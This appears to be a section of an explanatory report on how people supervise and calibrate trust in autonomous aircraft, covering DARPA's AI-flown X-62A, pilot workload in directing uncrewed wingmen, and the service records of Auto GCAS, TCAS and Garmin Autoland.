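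A pilot who has learned to wait for prompts relies on the attention system as well as the AI pilot. If the attention system misses a dangerous moment, that pilot will look up later than one in the habit of checking. Safety therefore depends on how often the attention system fails to prompt, and on whether it fails in the same situations as the AI pilot.

The rise in trust is harder to judge than the improvements in performance and workload. Turning on the attention system did not make the AI fly better, so the added trust was an improvement only if pilots had trusted the AI too little before. If they had trusted it about the right amount, they now trusted it too much. A test of calibration would vary how well the AI flew and check whether pilots' trust rose and fell with it. To improve calibration, the attention system would have to make trust follow the AI's performance more closely, including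 when the AI flew worse.

In 2024 the research continued at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where two of the laboratory's L-29s spent thirty days, partly for a project on trust in autonomy called Have Fortitude (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and the Operator Performance Laboratory partner*). Smith, an Air Force test pilot studying for a doctorate at Iowa, took part.

Another approach is to adapt the aircraft to the pilot. *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes automatic safety limits that change with the operator's measured attention. An aircraft with these limits could, for instance, stay farther from danger while its operator looks elsewhere. This avoids interrupting a busy person, which matters when time is short. The method still relies on gaze as a sign of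 attention, and a person can look straight at an aircraft while thinking about something else.

### The X-62A dogfights and the unused switch

The AI actually controlled the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards. DARPA had planned to fly the software on small drones first, but skipped that stage and saved a year or more. On the early flights, the front-seat pilot ran the tests while the back-seat pilot acted as safety pilot and watched the wider situation, programme manager Ryan Hefron explained in Popular Science's *Why DARPA put AI at the controls of a fighter jet*.

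The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The Air Force's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. In September 2023 the AI flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes this as the first such test in the air. The AI began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

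If that was their closing speed, the aircraft would cover 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds, so the safety pilots had to decide beforehand what would make them take over.

The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently, but Kohler reports that they never needed the safety switch during the dogfights. Hefron also told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots never had to take control from the AI in the flights leading up to the dogfights. It is unclear how many flights each statement covers, because the magazine places all 21 flights before the dogfights, while DefenseScoop's dates for the flights run into the month of the dogfights.

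Expert pilots sat in the aircraft, free to stop the software, and found no reason to intervene as they watched it fly close to another jet. This is good evidence that the test was well prepared, and it counters the objection that software trained in simulation would be unmanageable in a real fighter.

Completing 21 flights without an intervention is much weaker evidence of how reliable the software is. If every flight had used the same software in similar conditions, an AI that needed an intervention on 13 per cent of flights would still have had one chance in 20 of achieving this. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the team would need about 3,000 flights without an intervention. Counting separate fights would be more informative than counting flights, because a flight can include several. The team also kept rewriting the software, sometimes within a day, so success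 on an early flight is little evidence of how reliable later versions were.

Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that, in addition to using safety pilots, the team wrote safety rules into the AI pilot and added other safeguards. If one of those rules kept the aircraft from making a dangerous manoeuvre, the safety pilot had nothing to correct. This is sound design, but it means the unused switch reflects the whole system, not just the learned software.

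The record is also weak evidence about trust, because a pilot with well-judged trust and a pilot who would never have intervened produce the same record when nothing goes wrong. The safety pilots spoiled no good actions in the dogfights, so f in the break-even condition was zero. Nobody can estimate d, the share of errors that a supervisor corrects, because no error in those fights called for correction. Test pilots who have helped to prepare the software are also likely to recognise its normal behaviour. A squadron pilot meeting it for the first time might have stopped several harmless turns.

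Officials have not released the results of the fights. Hefron told reporters that asking who won "doesn't necessarily capture the nuance" of the tests. That is fair for a safety test, since an aircraft can lose every fight without endangering anyone. But a pilot deciding whether to leave the AI in control of a fight also needs to know how likely the AI is to win, which is Taylor's P(auto). Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the pilots' trust matched the AI's skill.

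James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, told Breaking Defense that there was not yet a way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The software's reasoning can be opaque, so engineers cannot simply inspect it and must rely heavily on tests.

Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in the AI-piloted X-62A in May 2024 while it fought another F-16 at more than 550 miles an hour, sometimes less than 1,000 feet away. Fortune (2024) reported that after about an hour in the air, he said he would trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons in war. The flight had given him direct experience of the AI's manoeuvring, but little reason to trust it with the different task of choosing whether to fire.

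### From simulated targets to real sensors

The Air Force has since been upgrading the X-62A's sensors and computers. In December 2025 the defence company RTX announced that it would supply a new radar. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes two series of tests that the Test Pilot School ran in April 2026, before installing the radar.

In the HAVE HEAT tests, the AI intercepted a real T-38 jet using an infrared sensor, which tracks an aircraft by its heat. It flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that experimental aircraft like the X-62A had typically worked with simulated target data, while real sensor data is noisy and often incomplete. The tests therefore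 removed one of the software's main advantages in the AlphaDogfight Trials, perfect knowledge of the opponent's position.

Lockheed Martin, which developed the AI, calls the intercepts successful but does not report how many attempts failed or how often a pilot intervened. Steering into position behind or beside a target is also less demanding than a dogfight. Still, real sensors make the supervisor's job more realistic, because the AI may now act on a wrong position for the other aircraft. A safety pilot could notice the error by looking outside, but a pilot directing an uncrewed wingman from miles away might see only the same faulty track the AI is using.

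The other series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, included tests of stricter safety rules to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits that its users set. Such rules let people make some decisions before take-off, when they have time to think. If the software cannot fly the aircraft below a chosen altitude, the pilot doesn't have to catch that error. The pilot still has to catch the errors that nobody thought to forbid, which are likely to be harder to recognise.

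In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI pilot was also flying an F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, with a human on the loop. The jet is one of several ordinary F-16s converted by the VENOM programme, but there is only one X-62A. With more aircraft, testers could fly the same version of the software many times with different pilots, including some who had no part in developing it. They could also program the AI to make known errors at a safe altitude and record how quickly each pilot noticed, which would give the first direct estimate of d in a fighter.

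## Supervising uncrewed wingmen: test flights and workload studies

A pilot aboard the X-62A could always take the controls from the AI. A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) has no cockpit, so its supervisor can correct it only by sending an order over a data link. In most plans, the supervisor would do this while flying another jet. The US Air Force began buying CCAs before choosing the main supplier of the software that will fly them, and it has not published how many CCAs it expects one pilot to direct.

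### Orders, software and test flights

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two types into production, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. (The prototypes' designations begin with Y, as in YFQ-44A.) It did not disclose the contracts' value or how many of each aircraft it ordered, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) gives the later goals as 500 ready for combat by 2032 and 1,000 in all. Reaching 500 would mean roughly tripling the fleet in two or three years.

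Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI are competing to write the software. The Air Force plans to name a primary supplier by summer 2027, but Military Times reports that it may license software from any of six companies over six years. A common design lets it move software between types of aircraft. Competition may well improve the software, but some of what a pilot has learned about a wingman would be out of date after a change of supplier, as after any update.

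The F-22 is due to be the first fighter to work with CCAs, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*. F-22 pilots have practised with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone that stands in for a CCA. FlightGlobal dates the first of these flights to October 2025, but AviationPros gives November. Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026) describes the second flight and mentions that a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours under a ground operator. The YFQ-42A flight used Collins's Sidekick software, and Airforce Technology gives the company's account of it.

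| When | Supervisor | Uncrewed aircraft | What the supervisor did | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Directed it with a tablet | The companies involved |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot | One MQ-20 | Ordered patrols and simulated attacks | General Atomics |
| Announced February 2026 | Ground operator | One YFQ-42A | Managed a four-hour flight | Collins and General Atomics |
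| October 2026 | F-22 pilot | One YFQ-44A | Gave broad orders | US Air Force |

Crewed fighters flew beside both CCA types in the summer of 2026, but none controlled a CCA until October (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks the YFQ-44A performed on the October flight or which software it used (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The published accounts also omit how many orders the pilot sent and whether the aircraft misinterpreted any.

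The same gap makes the four-hour flight hard to interpret. Collins's description of four hours of autonomous operation would fit a flight in which the ground operator sent an order every ten minutes, or 24 in all. It would also fit one in which the operator sent an order every 30 seconds, or 480 in all, and supervising the aircraft took all of their time.

These accounts all come from companies with a commercial interest or from the service that runs the programme. They are decent evidence that the data links and software worked in these tests, but they provide no evidence about directing several aircraft, because each supervisor had only one.

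Australia's air force has experimented with pairing crewed aircraft with Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and the US Air Force has taken an interest in the results, according to *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says* (Losey, 2022).

### What the supervising pilot does

Suppose a pilot sends a wingman to guard a stretch of airspace. The pilot marks the area on a screen, assigns a patrol and sets limits, such as a minimum altitude and a ban on firing without permission. The pilot then checks occasionally that the wingman is where it should be. If the wingman finds a possible enemy, the pilot looks at the evidence and approves or refuses the shot. If the wingman does something wrong, the pilot takes back control by giving a narrower order, such as a heading to fly.

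Pilots can assign tasks and set limits before take-off, but they have to give approvals and make corrections during the fight, quite possibly while their own jet is under fire. In July 2026, a YFQ-44A struck a simulated target beyond the line of sight in its first live-fire test. Stassis does not mention who approved the shot or how long they had to decide.

### A surprising turn

In War on the Rocks, the test pilot Search describes overriding an unexpected turn on the first live flight of the programme's shared autonomy software in one of these aircraft. He ordered the aircraft onto a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the chance of another such turn and a possible mid-air collision. An expert on the software was on call throughout, but pilots will not have that help in combat.

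Search now doubts his own instinct to stop at every surprise, and compares supervising the software to handling a dog. He wants the Air Force to write an "agent manual" for supervising such software on any aircraft. The service already has manuals for particular kinds of mission, such as flight testing and patient evacuation, that apply to many aircraft. The new one would sort risks by task, such as staying inside a boundary or timing a weapon release, and compare the conditions expected that day with those in the software's training. It would also define the operator's responsibilities when conditions change. If one unit found that the software cut corners on an irregular patrol area, every unit could learn of it without the Air Force amending each aircraft's manual.

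He rejects three alternatives. Orders from senior leaders would take the decision about what is useful away from the people doing the fighting. Telling crews to expect the unexpected would be too vague to help. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is too general to set limits on parts of a system. Search has reviewed three draft volumes of CCA flying manuals and found no guidance that teaches operators to judge whether an aircraft behaving unexpectedly is "smart or broken".

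The case for stopping at any surprise is stronger than his essay suggests, at least in testing. If 90 of 100 surprising turns are right, stopping them all is worthwhile when a bad turn does more than nine times as much harm as stopping a good one. On a test flight near other traffic, a bad turn does far more harm than that, so the supervisor should stop every surprising turn, as Search did. Even if 99 in 100 were right, stopping them all would be worthwhile as long as a bad turn did more than 99 times as much harm.

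The rule works less well in combat. A safe heading was available during the search, but in a fight an aircraft that breaks off its manoeuvre to fly straight may become an easy target, so interrupting every surprising manoeuvre could do more harm than good.

A manual could settle much of this in advance. For example, supervisors could let a surprising turn continue while all other friendly aircraft are more than five nautical miles away, and send the planned heading if any are closer. Two aircraft closing at 800 knots would cover that distance in about 22 seconds. The distance could be longer for a pilot with little attention to spare. Such a rule would still stop some good turns, but the pilot could apply it in a second or two.

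It would also need data that overrides tend to prevent testers from collecting, because when a supervisor stops a turn, nobody sees how it would have ended. Unless testers replay the stopped turns in a simulator, they will know how many bad turns supervisors let through but not how many good ones supervisors stopped, and they will lack half the data needed for Search's probabilities.

### How many aircraft one person can direct

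Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can run. Neglect time, NT, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. They compared this with "interaction effort", the work of getting the robot going again, which they did not define strictly as time because much of it is thinking that nobody can observe. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, use interaction time, IT, in its place. The number of aircraft is then

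(NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

If a wingman can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one supervisor can manage 60/15 + 1 = 5 aircraft. While one aircraft flies by itself, the supervisor has time to attend to four others.

The formula assumes that every aircraft gets attention the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell add the wait time, WT, when an aircraft needs help and the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed:

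NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

With ten seconds of waiting per request, the number falls to 60/25 + 1 = 3.4, or three whole aircraft. The second formula counts waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. It does not, but the formula includes it as a penalty because an aircraft performs badly while it waits. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of what a person will manage.

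Even five is an optimistic limit, because supervising that many aircraft would keep a person busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people's performance dropped markedly once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Staying within that threshold would reduce the limit from five aircraft to 3.5, before accounting for any waiting. A fighter pilot must also fly their own aircraft. If that takes 60 per cent of their attention, the remaining 40 per cent is enough for two wingmen.

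Requests also tend to come together in a fight. If an enemy appears and five wingmen each need 15 seconds of the supervisor's attention at once, the last one waits a minute, even though the supervisor's average workload over the whole mission may still look manageable.

Trust affects the formula through neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich observed that people who do not trust a robot intervene much sooner. A pilot who checks each wingman after 30 seconds, when it could safely fly for 60, can handle only three (30/15 + 1). A pilot who trusts too much and leaves each aircraft alone for 105 seconds appears to manage eight (105/15 + 1), but each aircraft then flies badly for the last 45 seconds. A test that counted only how many aircraft a pilot could keep in the air would therefore give higher scores to pilots who trust too much.

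### What slowed the supervisors down

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of whom were serving officers or officer cadets. Nine had some flying experience, averaging 120 hours, but none had operated uncrewed aircraft in service. Each person supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, which ran several times faster than real time. They had to change the plan seven times in one session and 13 in the other.

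Interactions took 81.5 seconds on average. Aircraft waited an average of 35 seconds in queues and 264 seconds when nobody had noticed they needed help. In one typical case, an aircraft kept circling because its supervisor had forgotten to arm and fire. Unnoticed problems made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted number of aircraft by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of assistance people had.

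The 36 per cent cut applied to the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired by itself unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds. Even with this on-the-loop supervision, people lost track of aircraft. A less automated version warned of busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes to reduce workload, but people who had it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the aircraft.

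The experiment had only three people for each version, too few to rank the designs with any confidence. The researchers also measured the waits with just four aircraft. Queues lengthen as aircraft are added, so the formula is least reliable for much larger teams. The comparison of the three kinds of delay is more convincing, because unnoticed problems added so much more time than queues did. If the same is true in a cockpit, designers would gain more by drawing the pilot's attention to the right aircraft than by making orders quicker to give.

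### Pilots in simulators with four wingmen

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied people closer to those who will supervise uncrewed wingmen. Their employer, the simulator company CAE, funded the study. Fourteen military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flying hours, and 14 people with almost no flying experience flew an F-16 simulator while directing four CCAs from a tablet. In each of four missions, they had to tell real air-defence sites from decoys. The tablet combined the four aircraft's readings into a confidence score for each of five possible targets, and a score above 80 per cent amounted to a recommendation to attack. Participants could open each aircraft's own readings to check the score. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

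Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 as they flew. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the two missions that the researchers classed as having good advice and 2.37 in the two classed as having bad advice. Trust therefore followed the accuracy of the advice, at least when people learned the correct answer right after each decision. A pilot who orders a strike from 40 miles away may not learn it for hours, if ever.

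Scielzo and Lin also conclude that first impressions mattered, because trust did not change significantly when the advice improved or worsened partway through a mission. Such fixed trust would be dangerous with a wingman that flies well until its sensors begin to fail. But the paper describes the missions inconsistently. In the text, the third mission starts with three good recommendations and ends with two bad ones, while in the design table all five are bad. The two descriptions of the fourth mission also conflict. If the table is right, people placed high trust in a system that was wrong throughout a mission, and the conclusion about first impressions no longer follows.

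The researchers hoped to find a measure of trust that a display could respond to during a flight, but the results are not encouraging. Ratings given in flight did not significantly predict how well people identified targets, although a questionnaire after each mission predicted this moderately (a correlation of 0.41). Their main bodily measure was heart rate, whereas the Iowa flights had used gaze. The simulator's metal shell blocked much of the wireless signal. Heart rate did differ around moments that could affect trust, but the difference was tiny compared with its ordinary variation.

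Extra work did not have a clear effect either. In half the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. Higher reported workload was associated with poorer target identification in only one mission, and Scielzo and Lin suspect the boats were not demanding enough. The experiment shows that pilots can operate a tablet and four CCAs in a simulator, but it does not show how near they were to their limit.

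In the study of experienced pilots that PsyPost describes, each pilot also monitored four CCAs, making 24 observations of aircraft over six scenarios. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable aircraft. If each of those four had only one, about one observation in six involved a fault. Such frequent faults give pilots good reason to keep checking, so the unnoticed problems that Cummings and Mitchell recorded might go undetected for even longer with a more reliable wingman.

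The US Navy has run a simulation in which F-35 pilots used tablets to command several CCAs. According to AviationNews.eu's *US Navy Demonstrates F-35 Control of Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, officials presented it as adding uncrewed aircraft without making the cockpit more complex. They offered no workload scores to support this. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, citing The War Zone, reports that a vice president at the manufacturer General Atomics admitted how hard it is to manage a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons. The report is second-hand, but the admission is more credible than the Navy's claim because it went against his company's interest.

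### From three wingmen to eight

Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and the Air Force's current expectation is unclear, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. Air Force leaders had earlier talked of two to five, with two the most likely. In January 2025, Major General Joseph Kunkel, who directed the design of the future force, said tests and simulations had shown that one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought, and with simpler software. The exact number is classified, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

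If all 500 aircraft in the fleet flew at once, the Air Force would need 250 supervising pilots with two wingmen each, or 63 with eight. For each ratio, the formula gives a rough estimate of how long the software would have to fly each wingman acceptably without the pilot's attention. The times below assume 15 seconds per interaction.

| Wingmen per pilot | Full attention, no waiting | Full attention, 10-second waits | 40% of attention, no waiting |
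|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 s | 25 s | 60 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 50 s | 98 s |
| 5 | 60 s | 100 s | 173 s |
| 8 | 105 s | 175 s | 285 s |

An aircraft on patrol could probably fly alone for 285 seconds, since a YFQ-42A has already flown for four hours with one person managing it. In a close fight, where the situation changes within seconds, nearly five minutes without supervision would mean leaving the whole fight to the software. A ratio of eight to one is therefore plausible for only some parts of a mission, and the Air Force would do better to publish a ratio for each kind of task than a single one for the whole mission.

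On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that the service risked "drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He said the mental load on operators in general was already overwhelming them. Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air power think tank, had raised the same danger four years earlier. In a report described by Losey, she urged the Air Force to involve operators early in the design and ensure that directing wingmen did not overwhelm them. Cropsey gave no measurements, but he has little reason to exaggerate a problem in a programme his own office is buying.

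He wants displays that make a complex battle simple for the pilot, as a phone's screen hides its electronics. That would shorten each interaction, and if it cut the time from 15 seconds to 10, the formula would allow seven aircraft instead of five. But a pilot approving a shot needs to know whether the system has made a mistake, which a phone's owner seldom does. A display that reduces four aircraft's sensor readings to one confidence score may hide the fact that the readings from three aircraft differ from the fourth's. Scielzo and Lin's tablet let people open the separate readings, which is a sensible compromise if the pilot has time to look.

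## Service records of automatic systems that act in an emergency

Some aircraft carry systems that act by themselves, or order the crew to act, when only seconds remain, because the pilot has no time to study a display or approve a rescue. Pilots have used two such systems for years, one that keeps the F-16 from hitting the ground and one that keeps airliners from hitting each other. A newer system, which can land an aircraft without a pilot, was first used in a real emergency in December 2025.

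### Pulling up at the last moment

Before fitting its ground-collision avoidance system, the US Air Force estimated that flying a working jet into the ground caused 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities but 26 per cent of aircraft losses, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The difference is probably because pilots who know their jet is failing can eject, while those who have fainted in a hard turn or lost track of which way is up do not know they need to.

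The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground. Warnings had not solved this problem. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), they gave false alarms, pilots did not always recognise them or respond correctly, and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all. Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

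Engineers used experiments to set when the software takes over. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The researchers called the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it would still work the "nuisance budget". For example, if a recovery from a certain dive must begin at least 5 seconds before impact, and pilots would choose to pull up at 6.5 seconds, the software has a 1.5-second window in which to act.

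Earlier systems used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to the time left before impact. A jet 1,000 feet up has 20 seconds if it is descending at 50 feet a second, but only 2 seconds at 500 feet a second.

The delay also makes false alarms rarer. F-16 pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a dive alone is weak evidence of danger. A dive that continues past the point where almost any pilot would have pulled up is much stronger evidence.

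Auto GCAS reverses the usual roles by letting the software overrule the pilot. The break-even condition still applies, where e is now the pilot's error rate and f is the share of safe flying that the software interrupts with a needless pull-up. If a pilot would crash in one dive out of 100,000, the software prevents 98 per cent of those crashes, and a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, then f must stay below about 1 per cent. The designers ranked their aims accordingly: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid the ground.

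Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and Defence Blog reports that they can also override it. But a pilot who disagrees with a recovery has almost no time to work out whether it is a mistake, so testing is the main protection against a bad recovery.

### What F-16 pilots say about it

Lyons and colleagues surveyed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base and interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes. The absence of false alarms raised the pilots' trust most. They also mentioned that they had seen the system work reliably in tests and that it pulled up the way they had learned to. Two arrows on the head-up display move closer together as a recovery approaches, which helped the pilots anticipate it.

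These pilots had unusual access to the system, and some of the researchers worked for organisations that had tested it. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots in the wider Air Force during the system's early years of service. They found that pilots generally received it well, though some factors lowered trust. In an online survey of 142 operational F-16 pilots, those who thought the system more useful also tended to use it more, though they may have come to value it because they used it.

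Hearing about a save could plausibly raise pilots' trust as well. A pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and Auto GCAS rolled his F-16 upright and recovered it. *Fruits of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that he later met the squadron that had tested the system. The same squadron had lost a pilot in a ground collision in 2001, in a jet without Auto GCAS. Ho and colleagues asked pilots about stories and the system's reputation, but such interviews cannot measure how much hearing about a save adds to trust. Researchers would need to question the same pilots before and after they heard about one.

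Lyons and colleagues worry about pilots who trust the system too much. A pilot who expects a rescue might fly lower or more aggressively, and could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can go. The system would then contribute to the danger it was meant to prevent.

### Counting the saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in the laboratory's earlier *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The page with the higher count is undated, so the total may have risen again.

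Even a few clear saves are strong evidence that Auto GCAS works, because an unconscious pilot cannot pull up. But a list of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and the recoveries that were needless. The laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of fatal ground collisions does not supply the missing counts, because according to Lyons and colleagues the figure is the share of past accidents that engineers designed the system to prevent.

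The number of recorded saves would also rise if pilots became reckless. Suppose that ten F-16s would have hit the ground over some period without the system. If pilots who rely on it get into twice as much trouble, and it rescues 98 per cent of them, the Air Force will record about 20 saves, although the system prevented at most ten crashes. Comparing ground collisions per flight hour before and after 2014 would be a better test, especially alongside a count of needless recoveries.

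### Orders to climb or descend

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) usually relies on the crew to fly the avoidance maneuver. It uses signals from other aircraft's transponders to estimate how soon they will come close. It first alerts the crew to the traffic, and if the danger grows it orders them to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their orders so that the aircraft move apart. Aviation authorities gave these orders precedence over a controller's instructions after accidents such as the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

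Crews should begin to respond to an order from TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, within five seconds. An aircraft in level flight then needs about three more seconds to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, used a year of European radar data to check how well crews complied. It covered 1,176 first orders that lasted at least eight seconds.

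| Response after 8 seconds | Judged by the climb or descent rate alone | Allowing for reaction time and the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The methods differ most on opposite responses. If TCAS orders an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute to level off, a crew that responds as expected may still be climbing at 700 feet a minute eight seconds later. The simpler method can count this as opposing the order because the aircraft is still going up, while the second method counts the slower climb in the crew's favour. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, repeats the figure of 34 per cent, but Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that it is too high. The airline association IATA now recommends the second method in *Traffic Alert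 and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, and the results below use it too.

Even by that method, crews correctly followed only about a third of orders to climb or descend. They correctly followed 30 per cent of the 148 climb orders, responded too weakly to 41 per cent and did not respond to 24 per cent. Earlier estimates of compliance from American radar data were higher, at 41 per cent for climb orders and 59 per cent for descend orders.

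More time did not help much. After eight seconds, crews had not responded to 35 of the climb orders. Thirteen of these orders ended within the next four seconds. Crews still had not responded to 20 of the remaining 22, and had moved the wrong way in the other two. If the crews had only been slow, more of them should have responded by then.

Crews followed orders more often when the orders matched what the aircraft was already doing. Crews already climbing followed 40 per cent of climb orders, while those in level flight followed only 2 out of 22. None of the 16 crews told to descend from level flight did so correctly. The samples are small, but they suggest that crews find a surprising order hard to obey even when the rules require it.

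Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots did not follow TCAS orders. In EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, pilots reported not following 15 per cent of orders. The main reason, given in 45 per cent of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. American rules allow a crew to decline an order if they are certain they have the right aircraft in sight and can stay clear of it. But seeing the other aircraft cannot explain all the radar results, because crews also responded poorly at high altitude, where they are less likely to see the traffic in time. Pilots may also count a weak response as following the order, which would help explain why the survey figure is so much lower than the radar figure.

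Frequent needless orders may make crews less likely to comply. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that more than half of the orders in Europe came from two routine situations. In one, an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude while another cruises 1,000 feet above it. The climbing crew intends to level off, but TCAS reacts to the fast climb. Crews followed orders to level off more often than orders to climb or descend, perhaps because they were about to level off anyway. If needless orders reduce compliance, the effect may therefore appear in the rarer orders to do something the crew had not planned.

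Few crews reject TCAS altogether. Over 14 days, only 0.6 per cent of airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes with TCAS set to give warnings but no orders, and Michalski and Drozdowski think most of those settings were mistakes. A survey might find that nearly every pilot approves of TCAS, even if radar data show them climbing too slowly or not at all when it orders a climb.

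### Letting the autopilot respond

*Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) describes a mode Airbus built in which the autopilot carries out the collision-avoidance system's (TCAS) order while the crew monitors it. If the crew is flying by hand, bars on the display show how to fly the manoeuvre. All A350s and A380s have the mode, but only about a third of A320-family aircraft and A330s did in September 2021, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*.

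The change moves the crew from in the loop to on the loop. If they do nothing, the aircraft now climbs instead of staying where it was. That would help most with the 24 per cent of climb orders that got no response.

In simulations by SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, automatic responses that began within four seconds improved safety regardless of the share of crews assumed to follow orders by hand. Service data have not yet tested this as clearly. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but did not separate Airbus aircraft with automatic responses from those without.

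The autopilot would also follow unnecessary orders more consistently than crews do. Airbus therefore offers another function that reduces the number of orders in congested airspace, as its *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* explains. If designers take away a person's chance to ignore false alarms, they also need to reduce the number of false alarms.

### The first emergency Autoland

Garmin's Autoland can fly a small aircraft to an airport and land it if the pilot is incapacitated. According to The Air Current, a passenger or pilot can start it with a button, or it can start by itself after a sustained emergency descent. On 20 December 2025 it landed a Beechcraft King Air B200 near Denver. Garmin called this the system's first emergency use.

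Both pilots were conscious. They were flying from Aspen without passengers when the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet, according to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation. They put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged automatically. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands after Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator's chief executive as saying that the pilots then chose to leave the system engaged while they monitored it and tried to communicate. The aircraft was in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and they did not know why the pressure had failed.

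The US Federal Aviation Administration confirmed that the pilot lost contact with controllers and that Autoland activated, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The explanation of the pilots' choice comes from their employer, which has an interest in showing that they acted properly.

If the account is right, the pilots needed only to think Autoland was more likely than they were to land safely in those conditions, not to have complete confidence in it. Taylor proposed the same comparison for AI dogfights, between P(trust) and P(man). The ice, the masks and the unexplained failure all lowered P(man).

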